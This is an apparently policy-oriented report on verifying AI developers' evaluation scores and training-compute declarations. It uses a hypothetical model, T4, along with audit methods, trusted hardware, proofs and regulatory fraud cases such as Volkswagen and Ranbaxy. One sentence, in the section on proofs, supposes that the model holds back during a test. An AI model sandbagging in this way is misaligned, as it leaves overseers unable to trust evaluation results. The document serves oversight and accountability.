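Small lies near a threshold are much harder to catch. Suppose T4 actually solved 41 problems, or 20.5%, just over Tarnfield's limit. Changing a single result would avoid the extra safeguards. With 59 checks, the Office would have only about a 30% chance of finding the change. To reach 95%, it would have to recheck 190 of the 200 results. It would be simpler to recheck everything when a score is close to the limit, or to require the safeguards at a slightly lower score.

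The formula also assumes that Tarnfield hands over all its answers before it learns which ones the Office will check, and that the Office chooses which ones to check. A certifier has to enforce both conditions. The EU's Code of Practice doesn't guarantee them, since developers draw their own samples.

The Office must also be able to recognise a false answer. If it puts the same question to T4 again, T4 may answer differently even if the submitted answer was reported honestly. If that happens one time in ten, checking 59 honest results will produce about six mismatches. Regrading the stored answers avoids these false alarms, but then the Office has to trust that T4 wrote them.

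Even if the Office checked all 200 answers in a submitted run and found nothing wrong, it would not discover any runs that Tarnfield left out. Suppose T4 has a 21% chance of solving each problem, independently of the others. A single run will score 20% or less about 40% of the time. If Tarnfield runs the test five times and submits only the lowest score, it has about a 92% chance of staying within its 20% limit.

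To catch a developer that reports only some of its evaluation runs, an authority needs to know how many there were. It could require developers to register each run before it starts, so that they can't decide afterwards which ones count. Brundage and colleagues suggest several ways to find undisclosed activity, including rewards for whistleblowers and records of how the company used its computers. They also want auditors to draw adverse conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditors do.

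### Four levels of assurance

How much of this an auditor can do depends on time, money and access. Brundage and colleagues combine these into four AI Assurance Levels. They describe their cost estimates as very uncertain.

| Level | Time and access | Can find | Can miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks or a few months; several versions of the model through an API; some internal information | Dangerous abilities that appear in standard tests; glaring gaps in the documents | Any intentional concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
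| 2, moderate | Months; samples of test logs; interviews; deeper access to the model | Carelessness; cherry-picked results | Sophisticated fraud; undisclosed training | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Several years; full access to all models; continuous monitoring | Most concealment; major undisclosed training | Tampering with the monitoring; collusion | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous; unannounced inspections; checks on the hardware itself | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Completely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

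If a certifier doubts Tarnfield's 6%, audits below the second level won't help much. At the second level, auditors rerun a sample of the company's own evaluations to see whether it conducted them as described, and confirm that the tested model is the one in use. They still assume that the company isn't actively deceiving them. They might well find the 29% run if Tarnfield had carelessly left it in its logs, but probably not if the company had deleted all trace of it.

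An audit at the second level would also cost at least as much as New York's maximum fine for a first violation. Brundage and colleagues expected this level to become feasible by mid-2026. They thought the third might be possible in early 2027 and the fourth in late 2027, but only if significant investment began soon.

METR's work on GPT-5.6 Sol resembles the first level. METR tested the model through an API and received written answers from OpenAI about some of its key claims. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post before publication. METR says this review was meant to protect confidential information and didn't lead it to change any conclusions. But it acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on non-public information, and that the public shouldn't treat the evaluation as formal oversight. A certifier that relies on an outside evaluation should therefore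 ask who had the right to block its publication.

### Tests inside trusted hardware

An auditor could also have a machine vouch for the score. Some processors can create a *trusted execution environment*, a sealed area that even the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a system for running evaluations in one. For Tarnfield, it would work roughly like this:

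1. The Office and its testers agree on a test program and a set of questions.
2. The sealed environment starts up, and the hardware signs a statement identifying the software inside it, using a secret key that nobody can extract. Tarnfield and the testers both check this statement before they send anything.
3. Tarnfield uploads T4 in encrypted form, and the testers do the same with the program and the questions. Neither side sees the other's material.
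4. The environment calculates hashes of the model, program and questions, runs the test and produces one overall score.
5. The hardware signs a second statement that ties the hashes to the score, and the system publishes it in a log that anyone can read.

Tarnfield can't alter the score afterwards or learn the questions from the test. If it also runs the public version of T4 in such an environment, users can check that their answers come from the model that took the test.

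The prototype ran 500 prompts from each of three tests on a version of Llama 3.1, a fairly small model. The prototype's designers put the cost at 21.7 times that of ordinary inference (running a model to get answers) on a graphics processor (GPU). But the paper lists prices of $5.80 per 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words) in the sealed environment and $0.12 on the GPU, a ratio of about 48. The lower ratio seems to compare the GPU with an ordinary processor that wasn't sealed.

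The system was also very slow, at 1.84 tokens a second. At that speed, running T4 with 10,000 tokens for each of its 200 problems would take almost 13 days. Most of the delay came from using ordinary processors, and Schnabl and colleagues think GPUs with built-in sealing could reduce the overhead to about fivefold. Brundage and colleagues mention a trial of such GPUs involving Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, but it covered only small systems that weren't in commercial use.

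The prototype used a compressed model to fit into memory, which scored 51.4% on a test of general knowledge, while the uncompressed model scored 58.9%. The signed score belonged to the compressed version, so a certifier would need to know how far the two differ. Everyone also has to trust the company that made the hardware, and researchers have found ways to attack several such systems. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating the test on hardware from different makers, which would make a false score less likely but give thieves more chances to steal the model.

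### Mathematical proofs of a score

A *zero-knowledge proof* lets Tarnfield convince the Office that a statement about T4 is true without revealing T4's weights or requiring trust in a hardware maker. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to evaluations in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*.

The developer first translates its model into a long list of mathematical conditions that a correct calculation must meet, and publishes a hash of the weights. It then runs the test normally and saves the questions and answers. For each answer, it produces a proof that a model with that hash gave that answer to that question. It bundles the proofs or combines them into a single proof of the overall score. Anyone can check the result, usually in much less time than it took to produce. If a user later doubts that the model in service is the one that was tested,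 the developer can prove that a model with the published hash gave a particular answer.

In 2024, generating such proofs was far too slow for a frontier model. South and colleagues took 2,781 seconds (about 46 minutes) to generate a proof for a language model with only 250,000 parameters (weights), and generating text requires a proof for every token. A later system took about 2,646 seconds per token for a model with seven billion parameters, according to *DiFR*. At that rate, proving a 4,096-token reply would take about 125 days.

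Costs have since fallen. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, reports proving 4,096 tokens from a 32-billion-parameter model in 92.5 seconds on one GPU, for about 6.4 cents. At that rate, proving ten attempts of that length at each of 200 biology problems would cost about $128 and take about two days. Solberg works for the company that built Sable, but the company has released its code and measurement scripts, so others can check the results.

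Sable isn't suitable for T4 as it stands, though. Its proofs are not zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would reveal a secret model's weights. It also proves the output of a modified model that uses only whole numbers, because ordinary computer arithmetic can give slightly different results between runs. On one standard text, the modified version's top-ranked next token matched the original's only 86.3% of the time. On two newer models, the modified versions came within two percentage points of the originals on tests of general knowledge and arithmetic. A certifier could accept a difference that small for T4 at 6%, but not for a model just under its limit.

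Anthropic has used its FlashProve system, which hides the weights, on a model with 400 billion parameters. Solberg, whose system competes with FlashProve, says that a FlashProve proof normally covers just one token and that the system doesn't check the random choices a model makes when it writes. FlashProve can also serve only a limited number of batches before its protection runs out. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) describes a design for commercial services that removes this limit by masking the weights afresh in every proof. The design needs at least 32 bytes of storage per parameter, or about 13 terabytes for a model with 400 billion parameters.

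Methods that need less computation prove less. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that its method locks in a record of the whole calculation in 5.8 milliseconds, while an older system takes 388.3 seconds to prove an answer from a seven-billion-parameter model. The newer method then reveals only the values along a path through the model. Its proofs include some of the model's weights, so a company that keeps its weights secret might refuse to use them.

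Neither trusted hardware nor a mathematical proof can make a bad test informative. South and colleagues accept that a verified evaluation is "only as useful as the evaluation itself". If Tarnfield allows T4 one attempt and no tools, the proof will confirm only that T4 scored 6% under those conditions. If T4 holds back during the test, the proof will confirm only that it gave the weak answers. If experts grade the answers by hand, the proof covers what T4 wrote but not the grades.

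Omitted runs also remain a problem, because Tarnfield could prove five scores and file only the lowest. An authority could prevent this by counting only tests run in a sealed environment that automatically publishes every result, so a 29% run would be public before anyone at Tarnfield could delete it. But Tarnfield could first test versions of T4 on its own computers, then enter whichever scored lowest.

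## Can a declaration of training compute be verified?

A certifier that doubts Tarnfield's biology score can rerun the test, but it can't realistically check a compute declaration by repeating the training, because that would cost about as much as the original. It has to rely on evidence such as invoices, electricity bills, logs and saved copies of the model. This evidence is usually enough to tell whether a declared total is roughly right. It is much less useful when the total is close to a legal threshold or when the developer has left out a whole training run.

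An understated compute total can also do more damage than a false evaluation score, because it can put a company outside the American state laws altogether, including their ban on false statements about catastrophic risk.

### What counts towards the threshold

The American threshold of 10^26 counts both integer and floating-point operations, the two kinds of arithmetic that chips do. In the text published by the New York State Senate, the total includes the reinforcement learning that put T4 over the threshold, fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples), and any other material modification. California's SB 53 has the same rule, so a developer can't restart the count by renaming each stage of training.

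The EU's threshold is 10^25 floating-point operations, and the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain what counts toward the total. Developers should generally include all computing that contributed to the model's capabilities. The Commission will base its enforcement on the interpretation in the guidelines, though they don't bind developers.

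| Computing used for | EU guidelines | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| The original training run | Counts | Counts |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Counts | Counts |
| Generating training data that stays private, including data the developer discards | Counts | Not mentioned |
| Generating training data that is open to the public | Doesn't count | Not mentioned |
| Training a larger model that then teaches this one | Doesn't count | Not mentioned |
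| Training a separate model that grades answers during training | Doesn't count | Not mentioned |
| Experiments that only teach the researchers something | Doesn't count | Not mentioned |
| Testing the finished model | Doesn't count | Not mentioned |
| Repeating calculations to save memory | Doesn't count | Not mentioned |

The exclusion for larger models leaves a gap. A developer could train a very large model that it never sells, use it to train a small one, and count only the small one's training compute. The small model might gain much of the large one's ability while staying below the threshold.

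Verification can also depend on how companies divide the work. According to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, a company that modifies someone else's model generally becomes responsible for the modified model only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Work that another company does on the developer's behalf still counts towards the developer's total, so an investigator may need to read the contract between them.

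The EU lets developers estimate training compute by any method that is, in their best judgement, accurate to within 30% of the figure they report. They give the figure to two significant digits and must document their assumptions. A developer could therefore report 7.7 × 10^24 operations for a model that took 10^25 and still be within the margin. This doesn't entitle a developer to report a low figure when it knows the true total was higher. New York's law doesn't specify a margin.

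### Notifying the European Commission

Article 51 presumes systemic risk above a training compute threshold, and *Article 52* requires the developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold, or of learning that the model will cross it. Because developers allocate computing power before training starts, the Commission expects them to estimate the total before the main run and to notify it then if the estimate is above the threshold. If the estimate is below the threshold, they must keep tracking the total.

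A developer may argue in its notification that the model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. The Commission doesn't have to disprove this, and it "shall reject" arguments that are not sufficiently substantiated. Georgia's election boards, by contrast, must accept a doubtful submission. The guidelines ask for actual or forecast test results and strongly advise developers to add technical details, such as the number of parameters. Promising good safeguards won't help, because the model still has the risk they are meant to reduce.

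The developer must follow the systemic-risk rules while the Commission considers its arguments. A decision to accept them is not conclusive, because the Commission can reverse it if it later learns that the information was substantially incomplete, incorrect or misleading.

These rules work well against a developer that notifies and then exaggerates, but a developer that understates its total never sends a notification. The Commission can classify such a model itself and fine the developer only once it finds out about the model. Most developers of general-purpose models must document their training compute even below the systemic-risk threshold, and the Commission can request those records under Article 91. But the Act exempts many open-source developers from this documentation requirement unless their model has systemic risk, so an open-source developer that understates its total could also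 avoid keeping the records that would reveal the understatement.

Wouter Seinen, a partner at the law firm Pinsent Masons, said in 2025 that it was unclear how the Commission planned to audit calculations of training compute. The Commission has the legal power to ask for evidence, but the guidelines only explain how to produce an estimate, not how an official should check one.

The threshold may also change. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of it among the Commission's priorities, citing an internal note seen by the news service MLex. Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported in April that tens of models would probably cross the threshold within months and that the Commission hadn't committed to updating it. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under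 the AI Act* describes it as "currently under review". Raising the threshold would leave fewer declarations to check, but developers near the new threshold would have the same reason to understate their compute.

### Two totals for one model

Suppose Tarnfield trains a new model, T5, with 400 billion parameters on 40 trillion tokens. A common shortcut for large language models multiplies the parameters by the tokens and then by six, which is roughly the number of operations that each parameter needs for each token:

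6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 9.6 × 10^25 operations.

Tarnfield declares this total, which is 4% below the American threshold. Its hardware records show 50,000 chips running for 60 days, or 5.184 million seconds. Each chip can do 10^15 operations a second and worked at 40% of capacity:

50,000 × 10^15 × 0.40 × 5,184,000 ≈ 1.04 × 10^26 operations.

By this method, T5 is 4% above the threshold. The difference between the two totals determines whether T5 is a frontier model in New York. It would hardly matter in Europe, because both totals are about ten times the EU's limit and differ by well within the 30% margin.

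A certifier limited to Tarnfield's filing would multiply the three numbers, get the same total as Tarnfield, and record T5 as below the threshold. If the filing also included the hardware records, the certifier would notice that they contradict the declared total, but it couldn't tell which total was right without asking Tarnfield for more information.

New York's office wouldn't even receive a compute figure, because the listed contents of its disclosure statement don't include one. If T5 were Tarnfield's largest model, Tarnfield could decide that the law didn't apply to it and send nothing.

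An investigator would start with the 40% utilisation figure. For the declared total to be right, the chips must have averaged only 37% of capacity, so the whole dispute is over a difference of three percentage points. Utilisation figures can be uncertain. In its own worked examples, the European Commission assumes 50% for two models because their published descriptions give only the hours that the chips ran.

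The investigator would then ask Tarnfield:

- Does the 40% include repeated calculations? Training software often throws away intermediate results to save memory and works them out again later. If this accounts for the three points, both totals are accurate, and T5 is below the threshold if New York ignores repeated calculations as the EU does.
- Did the chips process more than 40 trillion tokens? The hardware total would fit 43.2 trillion. A developer can also understate tokens by counting repeated text only once. One model in the Commission's examples trained on 61 billion tokens 164 times over, which comes to about 10 trillion.
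- How long were the passages? The shortcut leaves out some work that grows with the length of the text a model reads at once. For a model of T5's size and passages of about 8,000 tokens, this could add roughly 4%, enough to bring T5 to the threshold.
- What happened after the 60 days? T5 needs only another 4 × 10^24 operations to reach 10^26, and the same chips could do that in about two days and eight hours.

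The last question is probably the most useful, because reinforcement learning on a frontier model can easily take longer than that. The investigator should also ask for the budget that Tarnfield approved before training began. New York's definition of a frontier developer covers a company that "intends to use" enough computing power, so a plan for 1.1 × 10^26 operations would be good evidence against Tarnfield even if the logs were ambiguous.

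An attorney general would have to prove that T5 exceeded the threshold, and the two estimates differ by only 8%. Tarnfield would probably win if it had an honest explanation for the gap and had kept no better records. A regulator that borrowed the EU's 30% margin would therefore look closely at any declaration between 7.7 × 10^25 and 10^26, even without signs of dishonesty.

### Checking the records

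*Cloud and chip records.* If Tarnfield rented its chips, the cloud company's invoice should show 72 million chip-hours. The invoice is independent evidence of how many chips ran and for how long, and it's hard to forge without the cloud company's help. It doesn't show how heavily the chips were used or what they were computing. Several of the largest developers own their data centres, so they have no outside invoice, and some cloud companies are major investors in the developers they serve. A state attorney general can usually subpoena a cloud company's records. The European Commission sends its Article 91 requests to the model's developer, so it may have to rely on the developer's copies.

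The United States began building a federal system for collecting such information. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report training runs above 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Owners of computing clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations a second also had to report the clusters' location and computing power. Officials could therefore have compared a company's declared training with the machines it owned, although Tarnfield's 50,000 chips would have reached only half the reporting threshold for clusters. In 2024 the Commerce Department proposed rules requiring quarterly reports, and requiring cloud companies to report large training runs by foreign customers. It had finalised neither proposal when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. The state laws use the 10^26 threshold but do not require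 reports on clusters.

*Power use.* With cooling and networking, 50,000 chips of this kind draw roughly 70 megawatts. Over 60 days they would use about 100 gigawatt-hours, so a utility's records would show that something very large was running. The records wouldn't distinguish 37% utilisation from 40%, or show whether the chips were training T5 or answering customers' questions. A data centre that generates its own electricity may have no utility bill, but its fuel supplier should have sales records. Since 2024 the EU has required all but small data centres to report their energy use, but a yearly total for a building reveals little about one training run. Researchers at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, have estimated the power capacity of the largest AI data centres from satellite images and permits. These estimates help in finding sites, but not in measuring how much any model used.

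*Training logs.* Training software normally records each step, including how much text the model processed and how long the step took. If T5 trained in a million steps of 40 million tokens, each step should have taken a little over five seconds. An investigator can compare the logs with the invoice and with the dates on engineers' messages about crashes and restarts. Developers already keep such logs for their own use, so providing them would take little extra work. But a dishonest developer can delete or rewrite them, and, as with test logs, no American frontier law requires developers to keep them. Signatories of the EU's Code of Practice have to document their training, but not necessarily keep every log.

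*Saved snapshots.* Developers save copies of a model during training so that they can resume after a failure. An inspector can start from one snapshot, repeat the training up to the next, and check whether the result matches it. With 1,000 evenly spaced snapshots of T5, repeating one interval would take the original 50,000 chips about 86 minutes. Storing all the snapshots would take roughly 5.6 petabytes, which a company that can train T5 could afford.

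Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed a check that takes less compute in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023). A model briefly does better than usual on text it has just seen, so an inspector can test whether a snapshot fits the claimed order of the training data. They tried this on models far smaller than T5. Other researchers have forged the snapshots that earlier verification methods relied on. Repeating an honest training run can also give slightly different results because of rounding in the chips, so the inspector has to allow some mismatch, which a forger may be able to exploit.

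A few matching snapshots show only that the declared training took place. Tarnfield has no reason to invent training, but it might want to hide some. To rule that out, the inspector needs an unbroken chain from the model's random starting values to the version on sale. Even that chain wouldn't include the computing Tarnfield used to generate training data.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes a proposal to send cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that doesn't answer in time may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns only whether the chip is in use. This protects the developer's secrets, but the auditor can't tell whether the chip is training a model or serving customers. Yonadav Shavit, whose work Belfield cites, proposed in 2023 that chips also store occasional fingerprints of the weights they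 are processing. The developer would then have to show that each fingerprint came from a declared run.

That would be the most direct evidence, but it seems to have remained a proposal through 2025 and 2026. Practical work has mostly focused on locating chips, because the United States wants to stop smuggling. The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, proposed location checks for exported chips, and Nvidia has developed optional software to do this. Location checks can't show how many operations a chip did for T5. Nvidia has also argued against building remote controls into chips, because hackers might exploit them. Counting operations wouldn't require remote control, but any reporting system needs protection from hackers and from owners who tamper with it, and millions of existing chips weren't designed to support such a system.

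None of these records proves much alone. An invoice, a power bill and a step log that agree are fairly convincing, because three organisations produced them for different reasons and a forger would have to change all three. Even then, an investigator would still be unsure about a gap as small as T5's.

### Iraq and undeclared work

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons, learned in Iraq that a declaration can be correct but incomplete. Iraq had declared its reactor fuel, and inspectors regularly checked that none was missing. In November 1990 they again accounted for all of it. After the Gulf War the next year, inspectors with much wider powers from the UN Security Council discovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, where inspectors had been checking the declared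 fuel.

The IAEA arguably always had the authority to look for undeclared material, but its routine inspections covered agreed points at declared sites. In 1997 its board approved the Additional Protocol, a model agreement that countries can choose to accept. Those that do must also report activities such as uranium mining and making parts for enrichment machines. Inspectors can visit more places, often with 24 hours' notice, and take samples to look for traces of undeclared work. Under the older type of agreement alone, the IAEA normally concludes only that declared material remained in peaceful use. It needs the wider access to conclude that a country has no undeclared material.

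Tarnfield could file a correct total for T5 and not mention another model that it trained in a subsidiary's data centre. T5's records would pass every check. To find the other model, a regulator would have to start with all of Tarnfield's chips and establish what each group was used for. If the regulator can't account for 50,000 of them over 60 days, there was enough capacity to train another T5. Belfield proposes usage reports from the largest data centres, with inspections to confirm them, for much the same reason.

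The comparison with nuclear safeguards has limits. Inspectors can weigh uranium and plutonium and compare the amount present with the amount expected. Nuclear work also leaves traces, and in 1992 the IAEA's samples from North Korea indicated that the country had separated plutonium more often than it had declared. A chip carries no comparable trace of its past calculations, and its owner can switch it from training to serving customers within minutes. A model's weights are some evidence of training, but they don't show how many operations the training took.

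The IAEA treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, and that amount doesn't fall much from year to year. But the compute needed to train a dangerous model keeps falling as training methods improve, so a regulator could gradually infer less about the danger from even a perfect count of operations.

Compute should be easier to supervise than nuclear material in some ways. Belfield notes that many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies, while the specialised goods that nuclear exporters control have between six and 59 manufacturers each. He also notes that frontier training needs huge, visible sites, though he accepts that his proposals would be less compelling if developers could spread training across many places or needed much less compute. A government can also compel a company within its territory to produce its records, whereas the Additional Protocol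 applies only to countries that agree to it. But an inspector who arrives after training has ended will find only the records that someone chose to keep, while a nuclear inspector who arrives late can still take samples.

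## What happened where certifiers relied on manufacturers' own test data?

Certifiers of cars, aircraft and medicines mostly rely on tests that the manufacturer runs, reviewing the results and perhaps repeating a few tests. Tarnfield's filing would reach the Office of AI Safety in much the same way. Volkswagen, Boeing, Daihatsu, Toyota and the drug maker Ranbaxy all gave certifiers false or incomplete information under such arrangements. The certifiers already had the legal power to look behind the submissions, but for years they lacked either a strong reason or enough staff to do so.

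| Company | What it submitted | Who exposed the problem | How long it took | What changed afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen | Laboratory emissions results | University researchers, then American regulators | About seven years from the first cars | Undisclosed extra tests in the US; road tests in the EU |
| Boeing | Safety assessments of the 737 MAX | Investigators, after two crashes | 19 months from approval to the first crash | Tighter limits on delegation; a duty to disclose safety-critical information |
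| Daihatsu | Crash tests and other approval tests | An insider, then an outside committee | Up to 34 years | The ministry revoked three approvals and told other manufacturers to check theirs |
| Toyota | Crash-test data | Its own review, then ministry inspectors | About ten years for the oldest tests | The ministry ordered it to reform its certification work |
| Ranbaxy | Tests of how long drugs last | An insider and American inspectors | Unclear; inspectors found it in 2006 | From 2012, power to demand records before an inspection and to bar drugs from factories that refuse one |

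### Volkswagen's diesels

Carmakers need a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to sell a model in the United States. From the 2009 model year, Volkswagen obtained certificates for diesel cars with software that turned the emissions controls fully on only during a test. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, according to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. The software recognised the official test from the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, the air pressure and how long the engine had been running, as Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests* explains.

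Volkswagen did not need to fabricate its test data, because the cars passed in the laboratory. EPA could have repeated the standard test many times and got the same result. Discovering the problem required measuring the cars in conditions that the software did not identify as a test.

Researchers at West Virginia University fitted a Jetta, a Passat and a BMW X5 with portable instruments and drove them on ordinary roads. The work was for a nonprofit, the International Council on Clean Transportation, which had hoped to show that American diesels were cleaner than European ones. The researchers weren't looking for fraud. The Jetta emitted roughly 15 to 35 times the legal limit and the Passat up to 20 times. The BMW mostly stayed within the limit, which made it hard to blame the instruments for the other two results.

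The researchers published their findings in May 2014, and Volkswagen took another 16 months to confess. It blamed technical faults and recalled cars for a software update, but California's Air Resources Board (CARB) tested the updated cars and found that they still polluted too much. CARB's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations* reports that Volkswagen confessed after CARB and the EPA demanded an explanation. The agencies were also refusing to certify its 2016 diesels, which probably mattered more. DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* reports that even the newest cars had a second set of engine settings that ran only during certification tests.

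EPA could respond under existing law. Within days of accusing Volkswagen, it told manufacturers that it would look for software like Volkswagen's in its own tests (Vehicle Service Pros, *EPA sends Notice of Violation of the Clean Air Act to Volkswagen*, 2015). It declined to describe the extra checks. The EU made road tests part of the approval of new models from 2017. Since 2020, the European Commission has also been able to test cars already on the market and fine their manufacturers.

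### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) authorises some of Boeing's employees to approve parts of a design on its behalf. The FAA approved the first 737 MAX on 8 March 2017, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* (2020). Two of the planes crashed within five months of each other, in Indonesia in 2018 and Ethiopia in 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a false sensor reading caused flight-control software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly.

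Boeing's safety assessment assumed that pilots would recognise such a fault and react within about four seconds. In a simulator in 2012, one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to react and judged the outcome catastrophic, but Boeing didn't tell the FAA. It also made the software much more powerful late in development. In 2021 the company admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA officials who decided how much training the plane required.

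Repeating Boeing's tests would probably not have revealed the problem, because the weakest part of the assessment was an assumption about pilots. Barnett and Thiergart want AI developers to justify assumptions of this kind. The majority staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure blamed Boeing's engineers and managers, but also "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA", in *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020). The committee's chairman, Peter DeFazio, told Good Morning America that the plane was "compliant and not safe".

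Congress changed the law in December 2020. The FAA must now approve the individual employees who act on its behalf. Before it delegates findings about critical design features, it must review the assumptions about how pilots will behave. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information, and the FAA can penalise those that hide it.

### Daihatsu and Toyota

In April 2023 Daihatsu, a Toyota subsidiary, admitted that it had rigged side-collision tests, after an insider raised the matter. It had modified the inside lining of the front doors on some test cars, according to Collision Repair Magazine, and the admission covered more than 88,000 vehicles. In May an internal review found that the company had also submitted incorrect collision data for two hybrids.

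Daihatsu then commissioned an outside committee, which found a further 174 irregularities in 25 categories of test, affecting 64 models and three engines (Toyota, *Notice of Additional Procedural Irregularities by Daihatsu in Certification Applications*, 2023). The oldest dated from 1989, and they became more common from 2014 (Fortune, 2023). In some tests, a timer set off the airbags instead of the sensors that would do so in a real crash. An official who examined one of those cars before the collision could have noticed the timer.

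Japan's transport ministry inspected Daihatsu's head office on 21 December, the day after the company passed on the committee's findings, according to Arab News (2023). In January it revoked the approval of one vehicle sold under three brands (Free Malaysia Today, *Certification revoked for 3 Daihatsu cars due to safety scandal*, 2024). In 2017, after Mitsubishi Motors falsified fuel-economy data, parliament had given the ministry express power to revoke approvals obtained by fraud. The ministry used that power to punish Daihatsu, but the power evidently hadn't prompted the company to come forward earlier.

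The ministry also told other manufacturers to check their past applications. By June 2024 Toyota, Honda, Mazda, Suzuki and Yamaha had all reported irregularities. Toyota reported seven models. In July the ministry announced that its inspectors had found problems with seven more that Toyota had missed or left out, so the company's own review had identified only about half of the affected models.

Some of Toyota's false filings involved tests that were harder than the law required. In one rear-impact test, Toyota hit the car with an 1,800-kilogram trolley instead of the prescribed 1,100-kilogram one. This was not the test it had reported to the ministry, but the car was probably at least as safe as the filing implied. A regulator that treats every false statement as evidence of danger would misjudge such cases.

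### Ranbaxy's drug data

To sell a generic drug in the United States, a company has to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) how long the drug lasts. The company stores samples at a set temperature and humidity and tests them at intervals, such as three, six, nine and twelve months. Ranbaxy, an Indian manufacturer, submitted results from many such tests at its factory in Paonta Sahib.

A former Ranbaxy executive, Dinesh Thakur, contacted the FDA in 2005 with evidence that the company was falsifying data. Inspectors who visited the factory in February 2006 found hundreds of samples in refrigerators, where drugs generally deteriorate more slowly. The sample logbooks didn't record the refrigeration. FDA (2009), a letter to Ranbaxy's chief executive, described other findings that nobody could have made from the applications alone. Ranbaxy had performed tests on the same day or within a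 few days of each other but reported them as several months apart. Some manufacturing records carried the signatures of employees who weren't at the factory on the dates shown.

After the inspection, Ranbaxy audited its own data in 15 approved applications and found 1,676 errors. But it kept sending the FDA false test dates for two drugs even after correcting those dates. It also submitted two conflicting sets of corrected reports for the same batches of another drug.

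In February 2009 the FDA applied a policy that it had published in 1991, after a bribery scandal involving generic drugs. It works as follows:

1. The FDA finds a pattern of untrue statements that casts doubt on a company's data.
2. It ordinarily stops its scientific review of the affected applications until it has assessed whether their data are valid, with exceptions where public health requires them.
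3. If fraud has made the data unreliable, it ordinarily refuses or withdraws approval, even if the company offers replacement data.
4. A company that wants to try again has to file a new application, identify what was false in the old one and have its chief executive or another responsible officer certify the new one as true.

Normally a reviewer assumes a company's data are honest and asks what they show about the drug. Once the policy applies, the company has to establish that the data are honest before the reviewer will consider them. Under a similar rule, one invented biology score would lead the Office to stop relying on T4's other results. The FDA applied the policy only to data from Ranbaxy's Paonta Sahib factory, which was fair to the company's other factories, but in doing so it assumed that the dishonesty was confined to that one.

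However, the policy has no effect until somebody discovers a fraud. Even then, the FDA took three years from the inspection to apply it to Ranbaxy. *Ranbaxy's Manufacturing Woes Deepen; FDA Invokes AIP Against Paonta Sahib Facility* (Karst, 2009) called invoking the policy unusual. Ranbaxy pleaded guilty in May 2013 and agreed to pay $500 million, according to the FDA's *Regulatory Actions Against Ranbaxy and Sun Pharma*.

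### Rechecking the auditors in Gujarat

Two field experiments in the Indian state of Gujarat give better evidence than scandals do of what happens when a certifier checks more. Plants there with high pollution potential must hire a private auditor to measure their emissions on three visits a year and report to the state's pollution regulator. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (some $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile factory cost about 40,000. At the price plants paid, many auditors can't have taken all the measurements they reported.

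Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system on all 473 eligible plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat. Over two years, 240 plants kept the old rules and 233, chosen at random, had new ones:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said.
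- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particulates (soot and dust), including 73% that were just under it, at 75% to 100% of the limit. When the colleges measured the same plants, 59% were over the limit and only 19% were just under it. Across all pollutants, 29% of audit readings falsely showed compliance. Auditors who fabricated readings seem to have picked numbers that would pass without attracting attention, so a regulator who suspects fabrication might look first at results that barely pass.

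The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Auditors who worked under both sets of rules at the same time reported higher pollution where the new ones applied, so the improvement didn't come just from choosing more honest auditors. But some false reporting continued. Auditors under the new rules reported 39% of particulate readings as just below the limit, compared with 14% in the rechecks.

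The plants also polluted less. Average emissions fell by 0.21 standard deviations, a measure of how widely readings vary. For organic pollution in wastewater that plants discharged without further treatment, that would be a drop of about 43 milligrams per litre, which is more than the legal limit of 30. A few extremely dirty plants under the old rules account for part of the difference, and capping the highest readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. The share of readings within the legal limits rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance.

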